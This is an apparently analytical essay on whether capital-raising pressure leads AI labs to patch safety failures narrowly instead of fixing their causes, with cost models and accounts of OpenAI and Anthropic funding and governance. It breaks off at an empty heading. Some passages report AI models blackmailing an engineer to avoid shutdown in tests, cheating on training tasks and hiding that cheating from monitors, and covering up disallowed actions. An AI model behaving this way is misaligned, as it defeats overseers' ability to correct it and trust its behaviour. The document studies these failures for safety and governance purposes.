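# Whether pressure from large capital raises shapes how AI labs fix safety problems

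## The question, the terms and how each case is judged

AI labs are companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and finds that it has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Few young companies can pay for that out of sales, so they hold capital raises, in which they sell shares or borrow on a large scale. A single raise can now bring in tens of billions of dollars.

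The models also fail in public. ChatGPT flattered its users for several days in April 2025, and Grok has posted abuse. After each failure the lab has to decide how to fix the product, and critics say investors' money shapes that decision. They argue that a lab that has promised fast growth will fix the behavior the public saw without addressing its cause.

The claim is that a capital raise, or the prospect of one, makes a lab choose a narrow fix where it would otherwise have chosen a root-cause fix. This is hard to prove and easy to overstate because it depends on what the lab would have done without the money. Showing that a lab made a shallow repair, or that it needed cash at the time, isn't enough. The claim also covers only the repair. Investors may well push labs to release models too early, and that may cause more failures, but a lab can rush a release and still fix the model's problems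 thoroughly.

Timing is a further complication, because the same raise could plausibly discourage deep fixes in the months before it, when the lab needs good figures, and pay for them afterwards, when the lab has cash to spend on slow repairs.

### Narrow fixes and root-cause fixes

A narrow fix stops the observed failure without changing its cause. A root-cause fix changes the cause, which may be the training rewards, the data, the product design, or the lab's process for approving releases.

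A language model's behaviour comes from training, so programmers can't correct it by rewriting a faulty line of code, as they often can in ordinary software. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company takes a base model, trains it on examples of ideal responses, and then has it write responses of its own. Reward signals score those responses for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The model's behaviour depends on the balance among many such scores. If the balance favours flattery, telling the model not to flatter doesn't change the balance.

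The same repair can therefore be narrow or deep depending on the cause, and the cause may be in dispute. OpenAI first responded to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared the two versions and blamed the old one, which included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone. If Willison was right, the edit removed the cause. A few days later, OpenAI said instead that several training changes had probably combined to cause the flattery, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If that was the cause, the prompt edit was a narrow fix.

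### Speed and depth

A fast first step is often right, whatever comes later. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangerous AI models that borrows from cybersecurity, separates containment from remediation. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, containment might be as simple as disabling that person's account. Remediation means changing the model so that it no longer helps anyone do this, and it takes longer, partly because the lab has to check that the change hasn't broken something else.

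European rules make a similar allowance. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), must send the authorities a first report on a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. That report has to cover what the company has done in response, but it can leave out the root cause analysis, which is due in the final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

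We can infer very little about a lab's motives from a quick, shallow first mitigation, and much more from what the lab does next. A lab that edits the prompt on Sunday and reworks its reward signals over the following months has made both the quick fix and the deeper one. If it stops after editing the prompt, the lack of a deeper fix needs explaining.

A hasty repair can destroy the evidence needed for a deeper one. The law firm Freshfields notes that, under the EU's AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. Overwriting a dataset or replacing the component involved could break this rule.

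### The range of fixes

The table runs roughly from the shallowest fix to the deepest.

| Fix | Rough time | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Minutes to hours | The model itself, which may ignore the new instruction |
| Output filter (software that blocks certain responses) | Hours for a word list, weeks for a trained filter | The model's tendency to produce the material |
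| Access limit (bans, caps on use, a feature for fewer people) | Hours | The behaviour, for everyone who keeps access |
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day | The training methods that produced the bad version |
| Retraining on failing examples | Days to weeks | The rewards and data behind the failure |
| Changed reward signals or data | Weeks to months | The approval process that let the failure through |
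| Withdrawal of the product | Hours to days | The cause, if the lab relaunches with the same methods |

Some of these times come from real episodes. By a Sunday, OpenAI had judged that its flattering update had gone wrong. It edited the prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that it says took around 24 hours. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days. The times for filters and retraining are rough estimates and will vary a lot with model size.

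The order reflects how much the lab changes or gives up, and ranking by speed would give a different order. Withdrawal is hard to place because it is quick and stops the harm completely, but it costs the lab all the product's revenue and repairs nothing on its own. It also gets harder as a product succeeds. Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before many customers had built anything on them, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once a model is built into thousands of other products.

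Retraining on failing examples can also mislead, because it changes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and so looks deep. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, considers a model that has learned to cheat on its training tasks. The lab can penalise cheating whenever a monitor catches it, or it can repair the tasks so that cheating earns nothing. The penalty leaves the reward for undetected cheating in place. In Hochberg's mathematical model, hidden cheating then pays better than open cheating whenever

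$$d_O - d_K > c$$

where $d_O$ is the chance that the monitor catches open cheating, $d_K$ the chance that it catches hidden cheating, and $c$ the cost of hiding, as a share of the reward. With a monitor that catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of hidden cheating, hiding pays unless it eats up half the reward. The lab would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the fix had worked.

This theoretical result has limits. On tasks the model is confident it can solve, the penalty can bring back honest work. Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which researchers had penalised signs of deception. Large gaps between a model's score on the tests it could see and its score on all the tests were rarer when the penalties were heavier. A narrow fix in training sometimes works, but the fact that a lab retrained a model doesn't show whether it addressed the cause.

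### How capital could press on the choice

There is little doubt that the pressure exists. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). He was talking about surviving while keeping the company's values, not about how it fixes any particular safety problem. Pressure could plausibly lead to a narrow fix through four mechanisms.

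The most direct channel is growth figures. Investors value a fast-growing company largely on its growth rate, often using run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. When Anthropic announced its raise that February, it also announced run-rate revenue of $14 billion, up tenfold in each of the past three years, and Amodei spoke of trying "to keep this 10x revenue curve going". A fix that makes a chatbot less engaging or removes a popular feature shows up in growth figures almost at once, while a hidden cause left in place may not show up for months, if ever. If this channel matters, narrow fixes should be most common among failures whose real cause is also something users like.

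A lab can also run short of cash. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because of poor profits or the cost of an accident. A firm that worries mostly about poor profits spends too little on care, while one that worries mostly about accident costs may spend more than is socially efficient. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the startup labs worry mostly about poor profits, because a startup that misses its promised growth can lose its investors and then has to close or sell. Evans and Gilpatric had harm to outsiders in mind, such as pollution, so the model fits a flattering chatbot less well than a dangerous one. The model also implies that a large raise should make a lab more careful once the money is in the bank.

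Another channel is investors' control rights, meaning board seats, votes, vetoes, or conditions on later payments. These powers can matter even when investors don't use them, because managers can guess what would provoke a vote. An outsider has a better chance of checking this channel than the others, because the powers are written into contracts and using them tends to produce letters and minutes.

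Staff also own shares, so the people who choose the fix may get much richer if the next raise goes well, especially if they can sell some of their own shares in it. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer on the related problem that managers hold a post for only a few years, so it is hard to hold them accountable for very rare accidents. But staff who expect to hold their shares for a decade have a reason to want the problem's underlying cause removed.

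### What else could explain a narrow fix

AI companies would underinvest in safety to some degree even if they had no investors. Bengio and colleagues describe a market failure in which many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, so the company that causes them bears only part of the harm and has too little reason to prevent it. Their example is software that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm. The law might make the company pay for such harm, but it is unclear how well existing liability rules will do this, since harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and several firms may share responsibility. This argument applies however a company is funded, so it gives a reason to expect shallow fixes in general, but not to expect more of them around a capital raise.

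Competition between labs is probably the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from pressure to raise capital. Bengio and colleagues point out that a lab which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. A lab inside a rich company such as Google would face that risk even if the company never sold another share. But labs raise money partly to compete, and investors back the labs that seem to be winning, so the two pressures usually occur together. Competition also doesn't always favour shallow repairs. Trout argues that it rewards labs for fixing frequent faults that annoy customers, such as made-up facts, and that the neglected risks are the rare catastrophic ones.

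A lab often doesn't know what caused a safety problem. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers frequently cannot trace how an input led a model to an output, and developers can't reliably train a model to behave as they intend. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) during the flattery episode that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". A lab in that position may have no root-cause fix to choose. Not knowing the cause only partly excuses the lab, because it can spend money on finding out, and whether it did so is also evidence.

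Urgency explains many shallow first steps, but it explains nothing after the immediate harm has ended. A founder's preferences, however, can last for years. If the person who controls a lab dislikes restrictions on what its chatbot may say, the lab will make narrow fixes whether or not it has outside shareholders, and perhaps even against their wishes.

### Five questions for each case

1. What failed, and whom did it harm?
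2. Which fix did the lab choose first, and what did it do afterwards?
3. What did the lab know about the cause when it chose, and what could it have found out?
4. What money was at stake: a raise under way or in prospect, growth targets, a shortage of cash?
5. What else could explain the choice?

The second question is often the hardest for an outsider to answer. Hochberg proposes that labs report each fix to an independent body. Each report would state whether the fix penalised the failure or removed its cause, and whether a separate monitor confirmed the result. No existing body appears to have both the access and the mandate to collect such reports from every lab. Without them, a lab's silence about a deeper repair is weak evidence that it never made one.

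The best evidence for the claim would show that a lab understood the cause of a failure, had a workable root-cause fix and delayed it, and would include a document or witness linking the delay to investors. A pattern would also help, such as one lab repairing similar failures more thoroughly when it had no raise planned. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a lab that raises money every few months will have a raise close to almost any failure.

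The claim would be weaker if a lab with no need of outside money made the same narrow fix in similar circumstances, or if a lab replaced its quick patch with a deeper repair as soon as it found the cause. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a lab giving up revenue or delaying a model to make a deep fix while investors are valuing its shares, and the more the lab gives up, the more this should count. Such evidence is weaker if the public was watching, because a scandal can also threaten a raise. OpenAI paused training after a security incident in July 2026, at a cost it described as significant, but as Hochberg notes, the pause followed a public breach.

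## When a narrow fix pays and how often it fails

Once a lab has contained a failure, it can stop there or go on to pay for a root-cause fix. Suppose for the moment that it cares only about money. Stopping at the narrow fix is then cheaper when

$$q + p\,s\,L < r + d\,m + p'\,s\,L$$

The left side is the expected cost of the narrow fix, and the right side is the expected cost of the root-cause fix.

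- $q$ and $r$ are the costs of making the narrow fix and the root-cause fix.
- $p$ and $p'$ are the chances that the failure comes back after the narrow fix and after the root-cause fix.
- $L$ is the total harm a recurrence would do to everyone, in money.
- $s$ is the share of that harm the company bears, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.
- $d$ is the number of weeks the root-cause fix delays the product, and $m$ is the revenue lost in each of them.

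An invented example, with costs in millions of dollars, has $q=1$, $r=20$, $d=6$, $m=2$, $p=0.5$, $p'=0.1$, $L=500$ and $s=0.3$. The narrow fix costs $1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 500 = 76$, and the root-cause fix costs $20 + 6 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 500 = 47$. A purely selfish company would fix the root cause and save $29 million.

It doesn't take much to change the answer.

| What changes | Narrow fix | Root-cause fix |
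|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 | 47 |
| The company bears 15% of the harm, not 30% | 38.5 | 39.5 |
| The lab is unsure of the cause, so $p'$ rises to 0.3 | 76 | 77 |
| All the harm counts, whoever bears it ($s=1$) | 251 | 82 |

If the company's share of the harm is halved, the patch becomes cheaper for the company than the root-cause fix, even though the root-cause fix is still far better for society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues describe this market failure. Doubt about the cause also makes the patch more attractive, since few companies will spend $20 million on a repair that may not fix the problem.

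The formula treats the two fixes as alternatives, but a lab can often do both. If the patch holds well enough to keep the product on sale while engineers work on the cause, the lab pays for both repairs but loses no revenue. The total is $1 + 20 + 15 = 36$, plus a little for the risk of a recurrence in the meantime, which is cheaper than either fix alone. The hard cases are therefore those where the deep fix requires the lab to hold back a product or make it less popular.

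### What a capital raise adds

Now suppose the company is selling shares during those six weeks, in a raise the size of the one Anthropic (2026) announced in May. That raise was $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, or about 20.5 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $47 billion.

Losing $2 million a week lowers annual run-rate revenue by $104 million, though the company will lose only $12 million in total. If investors apply the same multiple to the lower figure, they take about $2.1 billion off the valuation. To raise the same $65 billion, the company then has to sell 6.751% of itself instead of 6.736%. The extra share is worth about $144 million to the existing owners. Including it raises the cost of the root-cause fix from about $47 million to $191 million, which makes the $76 million patch the cheaper option.

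The valuation multiple turns out not to matter much, because it cancels:

$$\text{extra dilution} \approx \text{raise} \times \frac{52\,m}{\text{run-rate revenue}} = 65{,}000 \times \frac{104}{47{,}000} \approx 144$$

The choice depends on how large the raise is relative to the company's revenue. If the other figures stay the same, a raise of less than about $13 billion wouldn't change the choice.

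All of this assumes that investors apply the multiple mechanically. If they know the dip will last six weeks and look past it, there is no extra dilution and the root-cause fix is again the better choice. This is probably closer to the truth for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose run-rate revenue rose from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May (Fortune, 2026). That is an average rise of at least $250 million a day, so the dip in the example would be less than half a day's growth. But the narrow fix becomes the better choice if investors give the dip just over a fifth of its mechanical weight, as they might if they saw a one-in-four chance that the lost customers would never return.

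The example also assumes that the pricing falls inside the six weeks, that the company needs a fixed sum, and that whoever chooses the fix cares about the existing owners' stake. The last assumption matters because dilution moves wealth from existing owners to new ones and costs the company no cash. An existing investor who buys a proportional part of the new shares recovers what dilution takes away.

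If making a chatbot less flattering would permanently reduce its popularity and revenue, investors are right to value the company less. The owners then lose about $2.1 billion in value whether or not they sell any shares that year, so the pressure comes from owning the company and the raise adds little. The effect of the raise itself comes from temporary dips that investors mistake for permanent ones.

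A company in this position can also patch now and fix the cause after the raise closes. If the chance of recurrence is spread evenly over a year, eight more weeks on the patch add about $9 million in expected costs, far less than the $144 million of dilution that waiting avoids. A single raise should therefore lead labs to postpone deep fixes more often than abandon them, though a lab that raises money every few months may never find a convenient time for them. A raise also makes a recurrence more expensive, because a scandal could lower the valuation far more than a small dip in sales would. That favours whichever fix is most likely to hold until the deal closes, and a decent patch may be enough.

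### Underspending without a raise

The example assumed a value for $s$. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives something similar from how companies sell AI models. In the paper's economic model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that put a chatbot on their websites. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

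The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its fee, decides how much further safety training to do on its own data, and finally decides how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the provider's safety data and $k$ the firm's own. The cost with a perfectly trained model is $a$, and $b$ sets the penalty for imperfect training. A higher $\beta$ means that errors shrink faster as data grows. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that the provider's general data is less useful for a travel agency than the agency's own.

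The provider gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model, and how much of that value it can collect depends on its bargaining power, $\phi$. If firms pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider does a fraction $\phi^{1/(1-\rho)}$ of the safety training that would maximise the whole industry's profit. When $\phi$ and $\rho$ are both one half, that fraction is a quarter. The firms would together be willing to pay for more safety training, but each negotiates separately.

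But competition pushes the firms themselves to overinvest in safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so the firms generally spend more than would maximise the industry's profit. If the firms leave all the safety work to the provider and compete fiercely, even the provider can overinvest. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

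In this model, the provider can spend too little on safety even though nobody raises capital. But the model is a poor guide to some of the failures that matter most here. It covers lower-impact errors that shrink steadily with more training data, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. It assumes that more safety data always helps, so it can't represent a narrow fix that hides a problem. It has one provider and identical firms, and it assumes that AI won't let one firm drive the others out of business. It also assumes that the provider's reputation doesn't suffer, which seems wrong for ChatGPT because OpenAI sells it to the public under its own name. However, Tsoy extends the model to a provider that is liable for accidents and finds similar results.

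### How well narrow fixes hold

The value of $p$ matters a great deal, and labs mostly have to guess it. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic. In tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) first tried training on invented dilemmas structured like the test.

Training initially on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to misbehave lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data brought it to about 1%. But a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour, showed no such improvement.

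Anthropic used this kind of training in two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on.

Kutasov and colleagues traced most of the problem to the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and included no examples of the model using software tools. So the model hadn't learned how to behave when it acted on its own. One fix that generalized better was training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. It matched the best result on the tests with about one twenty-eighth of the data and did better on the audit.

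A lab that trains on its own test can no longer rely on that test to find the problem, a further drawback that the formula leaves out. Suppose the lab in the worked example put $p$ at 0.1 because of its excellent test results, when it was really 0.5. It would estimate the cost of the narrow fix at $16 million instead of $76 million and choose it in good faith. To outsiders, this could look just like a lab cutting corners for its investors.

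These experiments mostly used Anthropic's smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the better methods work. Anthropic hasn't solved the wider problem since. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, and now puts more of its effort into finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including attempts to cover up disallowed actions. The note doesn't give a failure rate that could serve as $p$, but it suggests that the blackmail case wasn't a fluke.

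A lab can also change its training data and still miss the cause of a problem. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example responses. They report that deleting the examples that show an unwanted trait, the natural remedy, often works surprisingly badly. They traced two traits, blackmail in a contrived scenario and confusion about the date, largely to the "teacher", the model that had written the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. A lab in this position could pay for what looks like a root-cause fix and end up with $p'$ close to $p$.

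There is also good evidence that narrow fixes can work beyond the cases they were trained on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude acted as an automated researcher and trained models to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark held back from the training, in longer audits and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

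One plausible reason this carried over when the blackmail training didn't is that each automated researcher had to improve several benchmarks at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three for privacy violations. A method that only fits the quirks of one test is unlikely to help on the other two.

The fixes also took little compute, with each training attempt running for about half an hour on a single chip. 28 experienced researchers with up to eight hours each did worse. If this works on the largest models, $r$ and $d$ will fall, and labs will face much less delay that could hurt a raise. However, public benchmarks already measured all of these failures, and a failure that surprises a lab often won't have a benchmark yet.

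### Recurring flaws in ordinary software

Software security comes closer to a count of how often narrow fixes fail. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Stone (2022), from Google's Project Zero security team, reviewed the 18 that came to light in the first half of 2022 and found that at least nine were variants of flaws the makers had already patched. Four of them were variants of flaws that attackers had used in 2021.

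Some of the patches were narrow in the sense used here. Engineers working on Windows and on Chromium, the code underneath Google's Chrome browser, blocked the path that the sample attack took but left the underlying flaw, and attackers found another path to it. A patch for Apple's iOS checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Other flaws came back by accident. Apple fixed one in its Safari browser in 2013 and reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers exploited it in 2022.

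The half-year figure is relatively high. In a separate post on the Safari flaw, Stone (2022) puts the share of variants in 2020 at 25%. Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild* gives the count for all of 2022 as 17 out of 41.

$p$ is the share of narrow patches that fail. Using any of these numbers as $p$ would be a mistake, because they show how many exploited flaws had an earlier patch behind them and leave out the patches that held. Attackers also look for variants on purpose, so the comparison is reasonable for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. It is weaker for a chatbot that flatters people without anyone trying to make it do so.

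Still, the list fits poorly with the claim about capital raises, because most of the software on it came from Microsoft, Apple and Google, which were very profitable in 2022 and didn't depend on funding rounds. Stone thinks better patching needs investment in areas such as staffing, incentives, testing and release schedules, and notes that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw completely. A company with plenty of cash can have all of these problems.

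### When a narrow fix is enough

Sometimes the narrow fix is right even for society. In the worked example, with all the harm counted ($s=1$), it is better if a recurrence would do less than $77.5 million of damage. A short product life also favors it, since a patch on a model that the lab will retire in two months has to work for only two months.

A narrow fault may also need only a narrow fix. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak, but they treated blackmail differently because they saw it as a sign of a much broader failure.

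There is also a theoretical case for fixing one problem at a time. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models a trainer who corrects an agent in some situations, which shifts the agent's biases and so affects how it acts in the rest. A trainer who knows how those biases can change does better by choosing situations partly for their effect on behaviour elsewhere. That advantage disappears if the biases could take any form, and the best policy is then to train on each situation for its own sake. A lab that has no idea how its training will generalise therefore has a reasonable argument for fixing the problems it can see, though that argument weakens as research like Anthropic's shows which kinds of training carry over.

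A lab can learn a lot by testing the repaired model on problems the repair didn't cover. Stone gives similar advice to software engineers, who should look for similar flaws elsewhere before closing a bug. In the blackmail case, the separate audit exposed the weakness of a fix that had looked almost perfect. Such checks usually cost far less than a root-cause fix, and the product can stay on sale during them, so a coming raise is not a good reason to skip them.

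## What investors are promised and what they can demand

In the worked example, a raise shifted the choice towards the patch only under certain assumptions about the timing of the raise, the company's need for cash and how investors interpret a dip in sales. The deals at OpenAI and Anthropic only partly fit these assumptions.

| Raise | Amount | Valuation including the new money | Share of the company sold |
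|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $81.3 billion on the stock exchange, $26 billion privately | About $1.5 trillion | 7.2% |

Anthropic's listing in November broke a record that SpaceX, the owner of the AI lab xAI, had set in June.

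### OpenAI's promise to restructure

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and investors' earnings were capped. SoftBank wanted a more conventional structure, and it could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. Investors in a smaller round in October 2024 had won the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years.

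Investors sometimes make very large sums depend on a company making a particular decision by a set date. In this case, the decision was about who would own OpenAI's profits, and the published condition had nothing to do with how the company repaired its models. The condition could still have made managers wary of anything that might upset the deal. ChatGPT began to flatter its users less than a month after the agreement.

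The condition also gave leverage to people who wanted more safety. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to block the restructuring, and $20 billion depended on their consent. OpenAI therefore had a strong financial reason to listen when they wrote to the company in September 2025 about deaths linked to chatbots and insisted on better safety.

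OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%.

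Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set out the safety terms for OpenAI in a statement of no objection. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

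None of the investor terms described here mentions safety repairs. This rule, which came from a regulator, comes closest to governing them. On paper, the committee could refuse a prompt edit and insist on retraining, but it is unclear whether it has ever done anything like that. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release.

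OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, decided to delay it. The security incident that led OpenAI to pause training happened between the two, in July. If pressure to raise capital weakens safety fixes, we would expect a shallow repair at that time. The delay gave OpenAI more time before public investors would judge its figures, but left the company dependent on private investors for longer.

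### Anthropic's listing

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic first filed, privately, on 1 June, a week after the $65 billion round. The company published its prospectus on 26 October and priced its shares on 18 November. Managers therefore knew for more than five months that public investors would soon value the company.

Demand for Anthropic's IPO was strong. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have brought in $58 billion to $64 billion. It sold 980 million at $83, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), a Reuters report. Some of that money went to existing holders, who also sold shares in the offering.

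The listing provides a check on the worked example, and shows that uncertainty in the share price would have hidden the effect of a small dip in sales. Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. With $107.3 billion of shares on sale, the earlier formula puts the dilution from losing $2 million a week at about $166 million, slightly more than in May. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that price, the 980 million shares would have brought in another $13.9 billion, more than 80 times the dilution in the example.

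Anthropic also did not urgently need the cash. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. It could have sold fewer shares or waited, which weakens the assumption that it needed a fixed sum by a fixed date.

The company's spending commitments are a better reason to worry about financial pressure. Mills (2026) puts its computing commitments at $750 billion in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. The lower figure equals about eleven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could also trigger defaults on other agreements.

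A lab with bills like these has to keep growing, even if its shareholders are patient. The lab looks more like Trout's firm that fears poor profits than its large cash pile would suggest. Most of the strategic partners that hold Anthropic's shares have no votes, but a supplier can enforce its contract without one.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company to its public purpose. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, with no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), those shares let the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and Anthropic intends them to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank,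 as a trustee.

The board has seven seats, and the trust fills four. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the listing. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan and had left its fourth seat empty. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. While the seat was empty, the trust's directors couldn't outvote the others, because each side had three directors and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties.

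The listing took formal power away from investors. Anthropic's seven founders received a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If investors' control rights were the main cause of shallow fixes, such fixes should have become rarer after the listing.

It is less clear who can get rid of the trust. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. But the company charter that loops examined required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders, to convert the trust's Class T shares into ordinary ones. So loops reasoned that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public then. The investors' rights agreement, which probably gave Razavi's seat further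 powers, was not public either.

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, has argued that founders and shareholders could neutralize the trust. Mowshowitz similarly concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust protects the company's mission from outside investors much better than from the people who run the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to take charge once enough founders have left, and describes it as a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

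Pressure from staff and investors can defeat a board without a vote. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023. After a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him soon left. They had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but they had little power to enforce that decision once the staff threatened to leave.

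The trust also chooses directors, which gives it only indirect influence over fixes. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) adds that the trust can stop company decisions. But a trustee who wanted retraining instead of a patch would normally have to act through the board, and the trustees may never hear about most fixes.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, so its directors may accept lower profits for the sake of safety, and they have very wide discretion over when to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the two, so people harmed by a model cannot. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that "the real test" comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

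### What staff own and when they can sell

The founders plan to give away 80% of their shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values that portion at $112 billion at the listing price, so their whole stake was worth about $140 billion, or $20 billion each on average. They own about 9% of the company but hold 50.1% of the general votes.

The pledge makes it less likely that a founder would patch a problem cheaply to get richer. But a founder who plans to give shares away may still want a high share price, to make the gift as large as possible.

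Other staff's holdings are probably worth at least tens of billions of dollars, though this is a rough estimate based on planned charitable giving. Inquisitr reports that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, staff pledges and the company's matching gifts could together provide $156 billion for charity. The fund is to receive 5% of the shares, worth about $75 billion, which leaves around $81 billion for the pledges and matching gifts.

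Employees' incentives depend on when they can sell their shares as well as how much they own. Private companies control the timing by arranging occasional sales. In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. When the board fired Altman in 2023, OpenAI was preparing an earlier sale at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. Staff therefore had a good deal of money to lose. They also had other reasons to want Altman back, including loyalty and doubts about the board, so their letter protesting the firing doesn't show that money motivated them.

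Staff can sell their shares on the stock exchange once a company has listed, usually after a wait of about six months. If Anthropic's staff face the usual wait, their first chance to sell comes around May 2027. Any pressure from their shareholdings might therefore be stronger in the months after the listing than before it.

### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

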